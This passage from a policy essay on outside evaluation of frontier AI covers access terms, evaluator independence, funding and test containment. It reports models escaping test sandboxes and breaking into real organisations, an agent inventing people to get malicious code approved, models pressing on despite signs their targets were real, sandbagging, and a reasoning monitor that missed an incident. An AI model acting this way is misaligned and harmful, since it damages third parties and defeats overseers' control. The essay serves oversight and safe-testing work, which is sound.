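White-box work in enclaves is further off. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) proposes a system that would let evaluators analyse a model's internals without seeing its weights. According to the paper, the hardware is ready, but somebody still has to build and test the layer that evaluators would work through. *Attestable Audits* (2025) instead presents a prototype that publishes signed results, so that users can check that the system they are using passed the audit.

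For now, the sensible combination is a controlled interface for experiments and a reading room for documents. Enclaves are worth the trouble when the test questions are secret and the evaluator would lose years of work if they leaked.

### Two access packages

Suppose a company promises extra safeguards once a model passes 60% of a private set of 100 hacking tasks. Its current model passes 30%, and the company plans an update to improve that model's writing. A second, larger model has just passed 55% in the company's own tests.

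| | Minor update | Model near the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | Early access to a helpful-only version and the chain of thought | The same, plus earlier checkpoints, fine-tuning and activations through a controlled interface |
| Information | What changed in training, old and new scores on the same tests, safeguard settings | The same, plus hacking material in the training data, full internal reports and failed transcripts, read on site |
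| Time | 20 business days, with an early finish if little has changed | 30 business days, starting on a checkpoint |

The update would have to double the model's score to matter, so the evaluator mainly needs to confirm that the update is minor. Testing the helpful-only version helps the evaluator avoid mistaking a change in refusals for a change in skill. Fine-tuning can wait if evaluators already fine-tuned the original model and it still scored well below 60%. A light round of tests may be enough. If the score has risen by more than about ten points, or the company can't explain what changed, the evaluator should ask for the larger package.

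The second model is so close to the threshold that a small error could change the decision. Its score of 55% on 100 tasks has a margin of error of about ten points either way from chance alone. The evaluator should request fine-tuning access first, because even some honest models gained about ten points from fine-tuning in the sandbagging contest, and a similar gain would raise this model's score to 65%. Access to activations should be the second request, as a source of leads. The evaluator can give up output probabilities in a negotiation, since they help little with long hacking tasks, and doesn't need a copy of the weights.

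Of the 30 days, the evaluator might spend three reproducing the company's scores, eight reading failures and improving the harness, seven on fine-tuning, five on the final runs, four reviewing transcripts, and three repeating the most important tests on the release version. If the company refuses to allow fine-tuning, the evaluator should report whatever score it reaches as a lower bound, and the company should add the safeguards as though the model had passed 60%.

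## Agree terms that keep the evaluator independent

An evaluator can tell readers that a company refused some form of access only if the contract permits it. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 required outside testers to get written approval before publishing anything. One excerpt also made the contract's terms confidential, so a tester bound by both clauses would have needed permission to tell readers about either.

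Readers deciding how far to trust an outside evaluation need to know who set its scope, who paid, which staff the evaluator could talk to, who approved the report, and what the company removed from it. Companies and evaluators disputed most of these terms in the autumn of 2026.

### The right to block a report

METR (2026) opened its review of GPT-5.6 Sol with a note on its independence. It had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post.

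According to a footnote, METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. METR was also free to publish anything that depended only on information that was public by then. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

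OpenAI could have used that right to stop METR from publishing concerns about Sol if those concerns came from records that OpenAI had kept private. METR's conclusions relied partly on benchmark scores and incident reports that OpenAI had supplied.

A right like this makes favourable reports weaker evidence, even if they are all honest. Suppose evaluators complete 100 reviews, 20 of them unfavourable, and companies quietly block half of those 20. The public then sees 90 reviews, 10 of them unfavourable, and concludes that about 11% of reviews find serious problems, when the real figure is 20%. METR reports no such blocking in Sol's case, but readers have no way to check for it across the industry.

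METR defends the arrangement as a way to work out how outside evaluations should run before formal oversight adds friction. It also thinks companies may reasonably check a report for trade secrets. Both points are fair, as long as nobody presents the result as oversight.

OpenAI's 2025 contracts define confidential information broadly. One excerpt covers the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released by the planned publication date, and the tester's own work on that model. A helpful-only version is never released, so results from it would presumably stay confidential after the ordinary model launched. Another excerpt ends most confidentiality after two years, but several generations of models can come out in that time.

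METR got better terms for its risk assessment pilot in early 2026. According to METR's summary, reposted by Backlist as *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public report. A company has good reasons to want to protect confidential facts, but an evaluator should refuse to let it change the conclusions.

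### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic pledged in September to give embedded evaluators employee-level access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that his company would do the same. But Reuters reported in October that in the negotiations that followed, both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

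On 15 October, Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR. It is developing three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.
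- In the second tier, evaluators get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public.
- The third tier has similar publication rights and adds employee-like access. METR is the only evaluator in it.

Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

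Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR can tell readers what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the removal, without revealing the information itself.

A list of categories fixed in advance is much safer for the evaluator than a general right to remove confidential material, because the company can't add a category after reading a paragraph it finds embarrassing. Excluding architecture still limits what the evaluator can examine. For example, if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in a form people can't read, that could weaken the company's monitoring, and METR might not be able to examine the cause.

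Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice. Six people with an employee's access also get as many documents as an employee does, and he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with them.

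Sampling partly answers this objection. If METR draws 300 monitoring records at random and finds no serious failure, it can exclude a failure rate above about 1%, by the same arithmetic as for test runs. METR must draw the sample itself, from a complete list, and even then it could easily miss a single disastrous incident.

The comparison with bank examiners has a second weakness. Examiners work for a regulator, so a bank can't remove them when they become inconvenient, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could withdraw the invitation.

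### What OpenAI agreed to in November

Constantin (2026) reported on 22 September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that OpenAI had named four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. One principle gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the terms for Apollo and Transluce with those Anthropic gave METR. The terms for Transluce come mainly from its post *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The terms for Apollo come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

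| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Team and time | Six people, starting in October | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks from early December |
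| Internal access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Code, data, training records and checkpoints relevant to agreed claims | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR like colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo publishes its own conclusions in two reports | Transluce has editorial control, but can't publish results on internal-only models |
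| Redactions | Narrow categories; METR can dispute them publicly | Confidential information, but never just because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect | Intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce can say if this meaningfully affected its conclusions |

METR's first assessment for OpenAI covers misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. METR can sample checkpoints, training records and monitoring data from that run and decide for itself what to look for. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of the company's monitoring but have not settled its scope.

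Goodfire's agreement is the least like an audit. Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training to help find and fix bad behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI's researchers are the "primary audience" for this work, although Goodfire will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks the agreement looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it shouldn't count as an outside check on the company.

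The most troublesome restriction is in Transluce's terms. Transluce will get at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about that model. Apollo has argued that some of the worst risks may arise during internal use, so the public may never read about the most important part of the work. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody above OpenAI's management will see them, which helps if the committee is willing to act.

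Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee.

Apollo has similar rights, which it calls "meta-transparency". They are worth insisting on, because a reader who knows that OpenAI withheld the logs for two weeks in March can discount a claim about March. But these rights can't replace the missing evidence. When a company withholds the records needed to settle a claim, the evaluator should mark the claim as unassessed, even if the company has a good reason.

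Under a more unusual rule, Apollo can't publish information based on what an OpenAI employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can look for a gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

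This protects OpenAI from having rumours published as findings. But asking for confirmation tells the company what somebody said, and on a small team it may be easy to guess who said it. Apollo should look for independent evidence first and ask for confirmation only if it finds none.

### Whether this is employee-like access

Altman promised "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that, and the critics say the same about the whole programme.

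Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx worries most about the limits on talking to employees, because evaluators need those conversations to learn what they have overlooked.

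Mowshowitz adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He likes the choice of evaluators and thinks the projects are worthwhile, but says they don't fulfil Altman's pledge. Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what assessors examine. (Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies.)

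OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

That is a decent defence of a pilot. Four months is also much better than what investigators got after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit were invited on site for two days, then invited back twice, for a total of six days. That is at most 18 person-days, compared with about 500 for Apollo's team of six. The Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents'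 work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

But OpenAI's reply doesn't explain why its chief executive promised something else. The agreement's terms are fairly precise and narrower than the pledge, so the lack of a standard doesn't excuse them as it might excuse a vague agreement.

METR had asked for much more in October. Reuters reported that METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, METR wanted access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including training code and simulation tools, according to Mother Jones. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first assessment would be narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

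METR's wording is better than "employee-like" because employees don't see everything. An engineer in the sales department may know nothing about training runs. Comparing the evaluator with an employee who studies the same question gives both sides a standard they can check. If OpenAI's own alignment researchers can search Slack for past incidents, an evaluator studying past incidents should be able to as well, unless the company can give a specific reason why not.

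#### The three dismissals

OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators. Mowshowitz writes that the ostensible reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration.

All three say OpenAI is retreating from Altman's pledge. Korbak called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to walk back quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, says that in his last week he watched external auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why this was happening when Altman had already committed to more, and nobody had a good answer.

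Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified. The researchers may have broken a reasonable rule, and people who have just lost their jobs have reason to be angry with their employer. But their account of the negotiations fits the terms OpenAI later announced. Mowshowitz is also right that the dismissals may frighten other staff, whether or not they were justified. Employees who are unsure how much they can share will probably share very little.

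An evaluator could reduce employees' fear of answering its questions by getting the company to promise in writing not to punish them for answers within the agreed scope. Employees should also be able to talk to the evaluator without a manager present. METR's request for private interviews covers only the second point.

### Standards for comparing the terms

Each evaluator negotiated separately, so readers have to piece the terms together from several announcements. A common format would make the agreements much easier to compare. One candidate is AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum operating conditions for evaluators. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot.

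If every evaluator disclosed its access terms, readers could see that one company had allowed private interviews and another had not. An evaluator could also refuse a bad clause by pointing to a published minimum, which is easier than asking for a favour. But disclosure alone doesn't make the terms adequate, because an evaluator might fully document that a company withheld everything important.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, instead grades how much assurance an audit can provide. Its AI Assurance Levels range from Level 1, which covers audits of particular systems over a limited period, to Level 4, where verification is continuous and has to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper has 47 co-authors, and MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes it as the founding framework of AVERI, an auditing institute led by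 Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI.

On this scale, OpenAI's pilots seem to be near the bottom, because they end after a few weeks or months and cover selected claims. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is probably higher, since it covers the company's practices as well as its models. None of them is close to Level 4. All the evaluators rely on the company for complete records, and a company determined to hide an incident could probably do so.

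Lower levels are still useful because an honest company can make mistakes that a Level 1 audit would find, such as a badly designed test. The higher levels would require far more time and access, and a reader needs them only to rule out deliberate concealment.

Companies prefer to keep more discretion. In the Frontier Model Forum's account of third-party assessment, developers may decide when and how deeply to engage assessors, based on what they expect to produce the most useful results. This makes sense for a company that wants help with its own testing, but much less sense when the purpose is to reassure the public, because the company can choose not to have its weakest work examined.

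Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising the work around claims instead. The developer makes specific safety claims, and the evaluator tries to verify or falsify them and reports publicly. This gives both sides a clear scope. Apollo's OpenAI pilot follows this pattern, with claims such as "models have not attempted subversion during internal use". A company may offer only claims it expects the evaluator to verify, so the evaluator should be able to add a few of its own.

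### Who pays, and who gets invited back

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or free use of its models, and says payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline payment. METR takes none from companies, and Transluce is taking no money for its pilot, though OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide the devices and workspace. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

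A promise that payment won't depend on the results rules out the most direct kind of influence, but the developer can still influence the evaluator through the prospect of future contracts. A firm that gets half its income from one developer has good reason to avoid upsetting that developer, even if every payment is unconditional.

**Donations** remove most of this pressure. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it can keep operating without any one company's goodwill. Donors have interests too, and few evaluators could raise that much. An evaluator that relies on donations should name its large donors and disclose whether they have a stake in an AI company.

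**A shared fund** would suit smaller evaluators better. Every frontier developer would pay in by a fixed formula, and a separate body would choose and pay the evaluator for each assessment. Developers would still bear the cost, but they couldn't reward a friendly evaluator with more work. The fund would need somebody trustworthy to run it, and there are currently so few qualified evaluators that it might have little choice among them.

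**Public money** pays for government institutes such as AISI. This avoids commercial pressure, though a government may have its own reasons to want a domestic company to do well.

None of these arrangements removes the evaluator's dependence on access. Even with unlimited money, METR could learn almost nothing about an unreleased model if the developer refused to give it access. Reuters reports that experts see this dependence as a problem with both programmes, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. A company can put pressure on evaluators without threatening them if each one knows that others would gladly take its place.

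METR's record is some evidence against the worst version of this fear. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and said it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how staff used its models, and METR thought the survey provided little information about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access than any other evaluator. OpenAI likewise signed its agreement with METR weeks after a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research published new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

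So far, companies have apparently kept inviting METR back despite its criticism. But METR is the best-known evaluator, and a company that dropped it after a bad review would attract attention. It would be easier to quietly drop a small group without METR's reputation or funding. Readers also can't know what an evaluator decided to leave out.

Staff who move between companies and evaluators create another kind of dependence. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which is sensible because everyone in the field hires from the same small pool. Ownership is a related problem. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. That decision speaks well of Goodfire's independence, but an evaluator that might sell itself to the company it is assessing should disclose that possibility.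 Evaluators should also disclose previous joint work. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on testing its training against scheming, so it may now have to judge methods it helped to examine.

### Terms to insist on

An evaluator won't get every term it wants. The most important is the right to publish its conclusions without the company's approval, because otherwise the company can block reports it dislikes, whatever the other terms say. The next is the right to describe the limits of the work. With both rights, an evaluator can report its findings honestly even if its access is quite narrow. If it has neither, it is closer to a consultant, however broad its access, and should describe itself that way.

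Redactions need a procedure as well as a list of categories. The company could have 14 days to propose redactions, with a reason for each, and the evaluator could publish if the company doesn't respond in that time. In the published report, the evaluator should mark every redaction, name its category, and state whether it agrees with the redaction and which conclusion is affected. For example, if a company removes the number of times its monitors failed, readers should still learn that a number is missing and that the evaluator's view of the monitoring depends on it.

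If an evaluator finds a working way around a safeguard, publishing it immediately could help an attacker, so it is reasonable for OpenAI to want to fix the problem first. The contract should set a deadline, such as 90 days, after which the evaluator can publish the finding without the dangerous details. Without a deadline, a company could delay the report until after the model's release, or until a newer model had made it irrelevant.

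The contract also has to cover what happens if the company ends the work early. The evaluator should keep the right to publish what it had found by then and the date it lost access.

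## Protect the model and contain the test

An evaluator with good access and good terms may be running a model that can break into computers, with its safeguards off. The methods that draw out a model's full ability make the test more dangerous because they remove the filters that would block an attack, supply real tools, and give the model enough tokens to work for many hours. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that hacking tests also reward persistence and creativity in working around obstacles, and that evaluators run them thousands of times.

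In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all broke into real organisations' systems during such tests.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards on its own systems, in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face's systems. An internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible.

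Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the weeks before the breach, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were leaving their test environments. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how the company found out that it was responsible. After an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they were already invalid. The outside investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026), so it didn't examine the earlier warnings.

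In the other companies' cases, the models didn't have to break out because they already had internet access. Irregular, the firm that had worked with AISI on token budgets, built the environments for all of these tests. The models had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional company's network. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, they did. One fictional company shared its name with a real website, and several developers' models attacked that site. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm normally checks for such overlaps, but its initial review missed this little-known site.

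After OpenAI disclosed its attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into a total of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April. In the worst case, a model extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic didn't notice the break-ins for months, and the two organisations it managed to contact hadn't detected them either.

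The search also missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have had a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the fact, which works for estimating a refusal rate but is a poor way to find rare, serious incidents.

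Anthropic and OpenAI each announced their Irregular incidents within six days of learning about them. Meta confirmed its own case after The Information reported it in August, according to Fortune (2026). Google learned in late July that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google felt this didn't require public disclosure. Google confirmed the incidents in September, after another press report.

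AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately gave agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker could. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to help win approval for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

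These actions began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine, and the institute stopped every run within an hour. AISI found the problem far sooner than anyone found the Irregular cases, even though its monitoring was for general security and wasn't designed to watch the evaluation.

### Whether the models knew the targets were real

Anthropic at first blamed the set-up more than the models, because the models kept writing that the systems they reached were simulated. It later concluded that what Claude wrote didn't justify such strong claims about what Claude believed.

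Its view changed partly because of a set of reruns. Anthropic edited the evidence shown to Mythos 5 and restarted the model from points in the original transcript. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the original incident, an internal research model had stopped by itself after recognising that its target was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran that transcript.

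Google's account deserves some caution for the same reason. The company said Gemini had stopped itself in all three cases and that its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Three stops are better evidence than one, but reruns are needed to show how often Gemini would stop.

Newer models seem to behave better. In a simulated test modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true, so the rate on real systems could be lower. But 30% is far too high for an evaluator to rely on the model to avoid causing harm.

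### Anthropic's conditions for restarting

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It restarted the internal ones after a brief pause, and by 31 August it had also let outside evaluators resume testing unreleased models. It concluded that it had relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has since added a classifier that watches for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

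Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, the test runs in a hardened sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only outside connection is to the model. The evaluator checks this before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator first work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope.

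The evaluator should also have the tested model try to escape its sandbox, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.

Another condition is to confirm that the task has a solution, because impossible tasks contributed to several of the incidents. Two of the Claude models started looking elsewhere when they couldn't reach their intended target. At AISI, a faulty prompt led some agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, although others misbehaved even with the right instructions.

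Prompts must state which targets and actions are allowed, and give the limits as orders. An order such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if somebody leaves the connection open. In that case, "You do not have internet access" would be false and would give the model a reason to treat real websites as simulated.

Finally, a monitor must watch each run live. Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents and found that the live ones caught the behaviour reliably. A different monitor, which read the models' reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. Irregular describes the opposite problem, that standard security tools flag most of a model's legitimate actions in a hacking test. Checking where the traffic goes avoids both problems in a sealed test, because any connection outside the permitted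 network is a violation regardless of the model's reasoning.

Others are making similar changes. AISI is adding live monitoring, tighter network controls and checks that tasks are solvable. OpenAI (2026) promised to review how it handles outside evaluators' requests for internet access or for reduced safeguards. Irregular says it has fixed the faults and plans to publish a white paper on safe testing. A critic quoted by The Record complained that Irregular's account gave outsiders nothing they could check.

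### The evaluator as a target

Evaluators also have to keep intruders out, because an account with access to a model that is unreleased or lacks safeguards is valuable to criminals. METR (2026) described two attacks on its own systems that year.

In March, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server through an app written largely by AI. A flaw in the app silently turned off its login check. An attacker found the server, obtained a key to METR's account for public models, and used about $600,000 worth of model time over three weeks. METR had received the credits for free, so no bill alerted it, and its staff were accustomed to heavy usage and odd error messages.

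In early May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models systematically probed METR's public systems and tried to phish its staff. During the same period, METR accidentally exposed a database of unpublished results. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they got any private data.

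METR sorts the data it handles into four categories:

1. published results;
2. unpublished results on public models, and the keys to those models;
3. results and keys for private models, hidden reasoning, or models without safeguards;
4. company secrets, such as training methods, release dates and internal incidents.

It restricts the last two with information barriers, so only some staff can access them. The barriers limited the damage in March because the researcher had no access to either category. They were weaker in May because somebody had put sensitive transcripts in a database meant for less sensitive ones. Evaluators therefore need to check what is in each database and who can open it.

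METR published its general approach to confidential information in February, before either attack. Afterwards it hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal systems, and added spending alerts where it could. It also did an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents had hacked outsiders.

### Checks before each run

These cases suggest a short routine for any test of a model with reduced safeguards.

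1. Get written agreement from the developer and whoever runs the environment on whether it has internet access.
2. Try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox. Then have the model look for a way out, under supervision.
3. Search again for every fictional company name and web address, since somebody may have registered one since the last run.
4. Solve the task by the intended route, in the same environment the model will use.
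5. Put the permitted targets, actions and network limits in the prompt, as orders.
6. Trigger the monitor with a harmless forbidden connection and confirm that it ends the run and reaches a person.
7. Issue new keys with a spending limit and an expiry date, and keep them outside the sandbox.
8. Decide who will notify the developer, any affected organisation and the public if something goes wrong.

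Evaluators should also reconsider the whole set-up for each new model. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and says it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough.

### The cost to realism and access

Irregular argues that some hacking tests need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet. A sealed test could therefore understate what a model can do.

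Often, though, the model needs much less than full internet access. AISI opened the connection so that agents could download tools, but an evaluator can instead put common tools in the sandbox beforehand or provide a read-only copy of a software library. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. For the few tests that depend on live websites, the evaluator can allow particular sites and watch the run closely. If that isn't safe, the score from a sealed sandbox is still useful as a lower bound, provided the report mentions the restriction.

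The other safeguards should affect scores less. A model with limited targets can still choose its methods inside the test network. A monitor will sometimes end a legitimate run, but the evaluator can treat that as an environment fault and repeat the run. A sealed network may make it more obvious to the model that it is being tested, which is a bigger problem for propensity tests than for capability tests.

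I worry more that security requirements will limit access. For up to five and a half weeks, Anthropic's pause kept outsiders from testing the hacking skills of its unreleased models. Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, and a thorough escape test could take much of that. METR can afford a security lead and outside consultants, but a group of five people probably can't. A company could also cite security when it mainly wants to avoid scrutiny or protect its intellectual property.

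Running every test on the developer's machines would save small evaluators some money, but it wouldn't guarantee safety, since the Hugging Face attack started on a developer's machines. The same rules should apply to developers and evaluators, and Anthropic says it follows its new practices internally. A developer that requires an escape test from an evaluator should be willing to share the results of its own escape test. It could also lend small evaluators a sandbox it has already checked, and finish the security checks before the testing window opens.

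## Know what laws and governments require

Developers are usually legally free to refuse an evaluator who asks for four weeks of access, a helpful-only model and the right to publish, although the law in a few places now supports part of that request. The European Union comes closest to requiring outsiders to test the model itself, through a code of practice with two large exceptions. The main US state laws require at most an audit of a company's procedures, and government institutes test models before release only because companies let them.

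### What the EU Code asks for

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", in practice the most advanced ones. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Companies can meet these duties by following the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, though Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they can also comply by other means. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

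An appendix to that chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers much of what evaluators and companies negotiate over. Companies must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that reduce the risk of both weak elicitation and sandbagging. They must match the elicitation skill of the malicious users they have in mind and the tools and harness the model will have in normal use.

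The Code defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, so the standard should rise as research improves. But a company and a regulator can easily disagree about what the state of the art is. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared this requirement with what eight developers had reported about their tests, such as flexible token limits in cyber evaluations. Such a comparison can't show whether a company tried hard enough, because two companies can both report "prompt engineering" after very different amounts of work.

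The terms on access are generous on paper, and they cover outside evaluators as well as the company's own team:

- **Model access** must be adequate for the evaluation. Where appropriate, it includes the chain of thought, output probabilities, activations and a helpful-only version.
- Evaluators get **information** such as the system prompt, relevant training data and past results.
- The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough **time** for most risks and methods. (Charnock and colleagues built their access levels around this passage.)
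- **Resources** include enough compute for long runs and reruns, and engineering help to find the bugs and refusals that lower scores.

A company could cite the words "adequate" and "appropriate" to refuse access to activations or offer a shorter window. Even so, an evaluator negotiating with a signatory should cite the 20-day figure.

The Code also requires that an independent evaluator have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reach its conclusions free from the company's control. It doesn't specify what share of an evaluator's income can come from one developer before the evaluator counts as dependent.

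After release, companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. A company can't retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, and normally can't block or delay their publications for more than 30 business days. This is much better than a contract that requires the company's approval before publication. The terms for pre-release testing are weaker, because the Code lets evaluators keep control of publication only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow.

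### The two exceptions

A company can skip outside evaluation of a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. To qualify, the new model must not introduce a materially different way of causing the harm, and any increase in its scores on relevant benchmarks must be negligible or minor. The company must also have no other reason to think the new model is riskier.

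This makes sense for a small, cheap model that is weaker than one already assessed. A new frontier model will rarely qualify, because it usually outperforms its predecessor. The comparison relies on lightweight benchmarks, and poor elicitation could make a stronger model look no better than the old one. The Code requires a wide safety margin for such uncertainty but doesn't say how wide.

The reference model may also have had little scrutiny. A company can use any model that was already on the market when the Code was published, provided it knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

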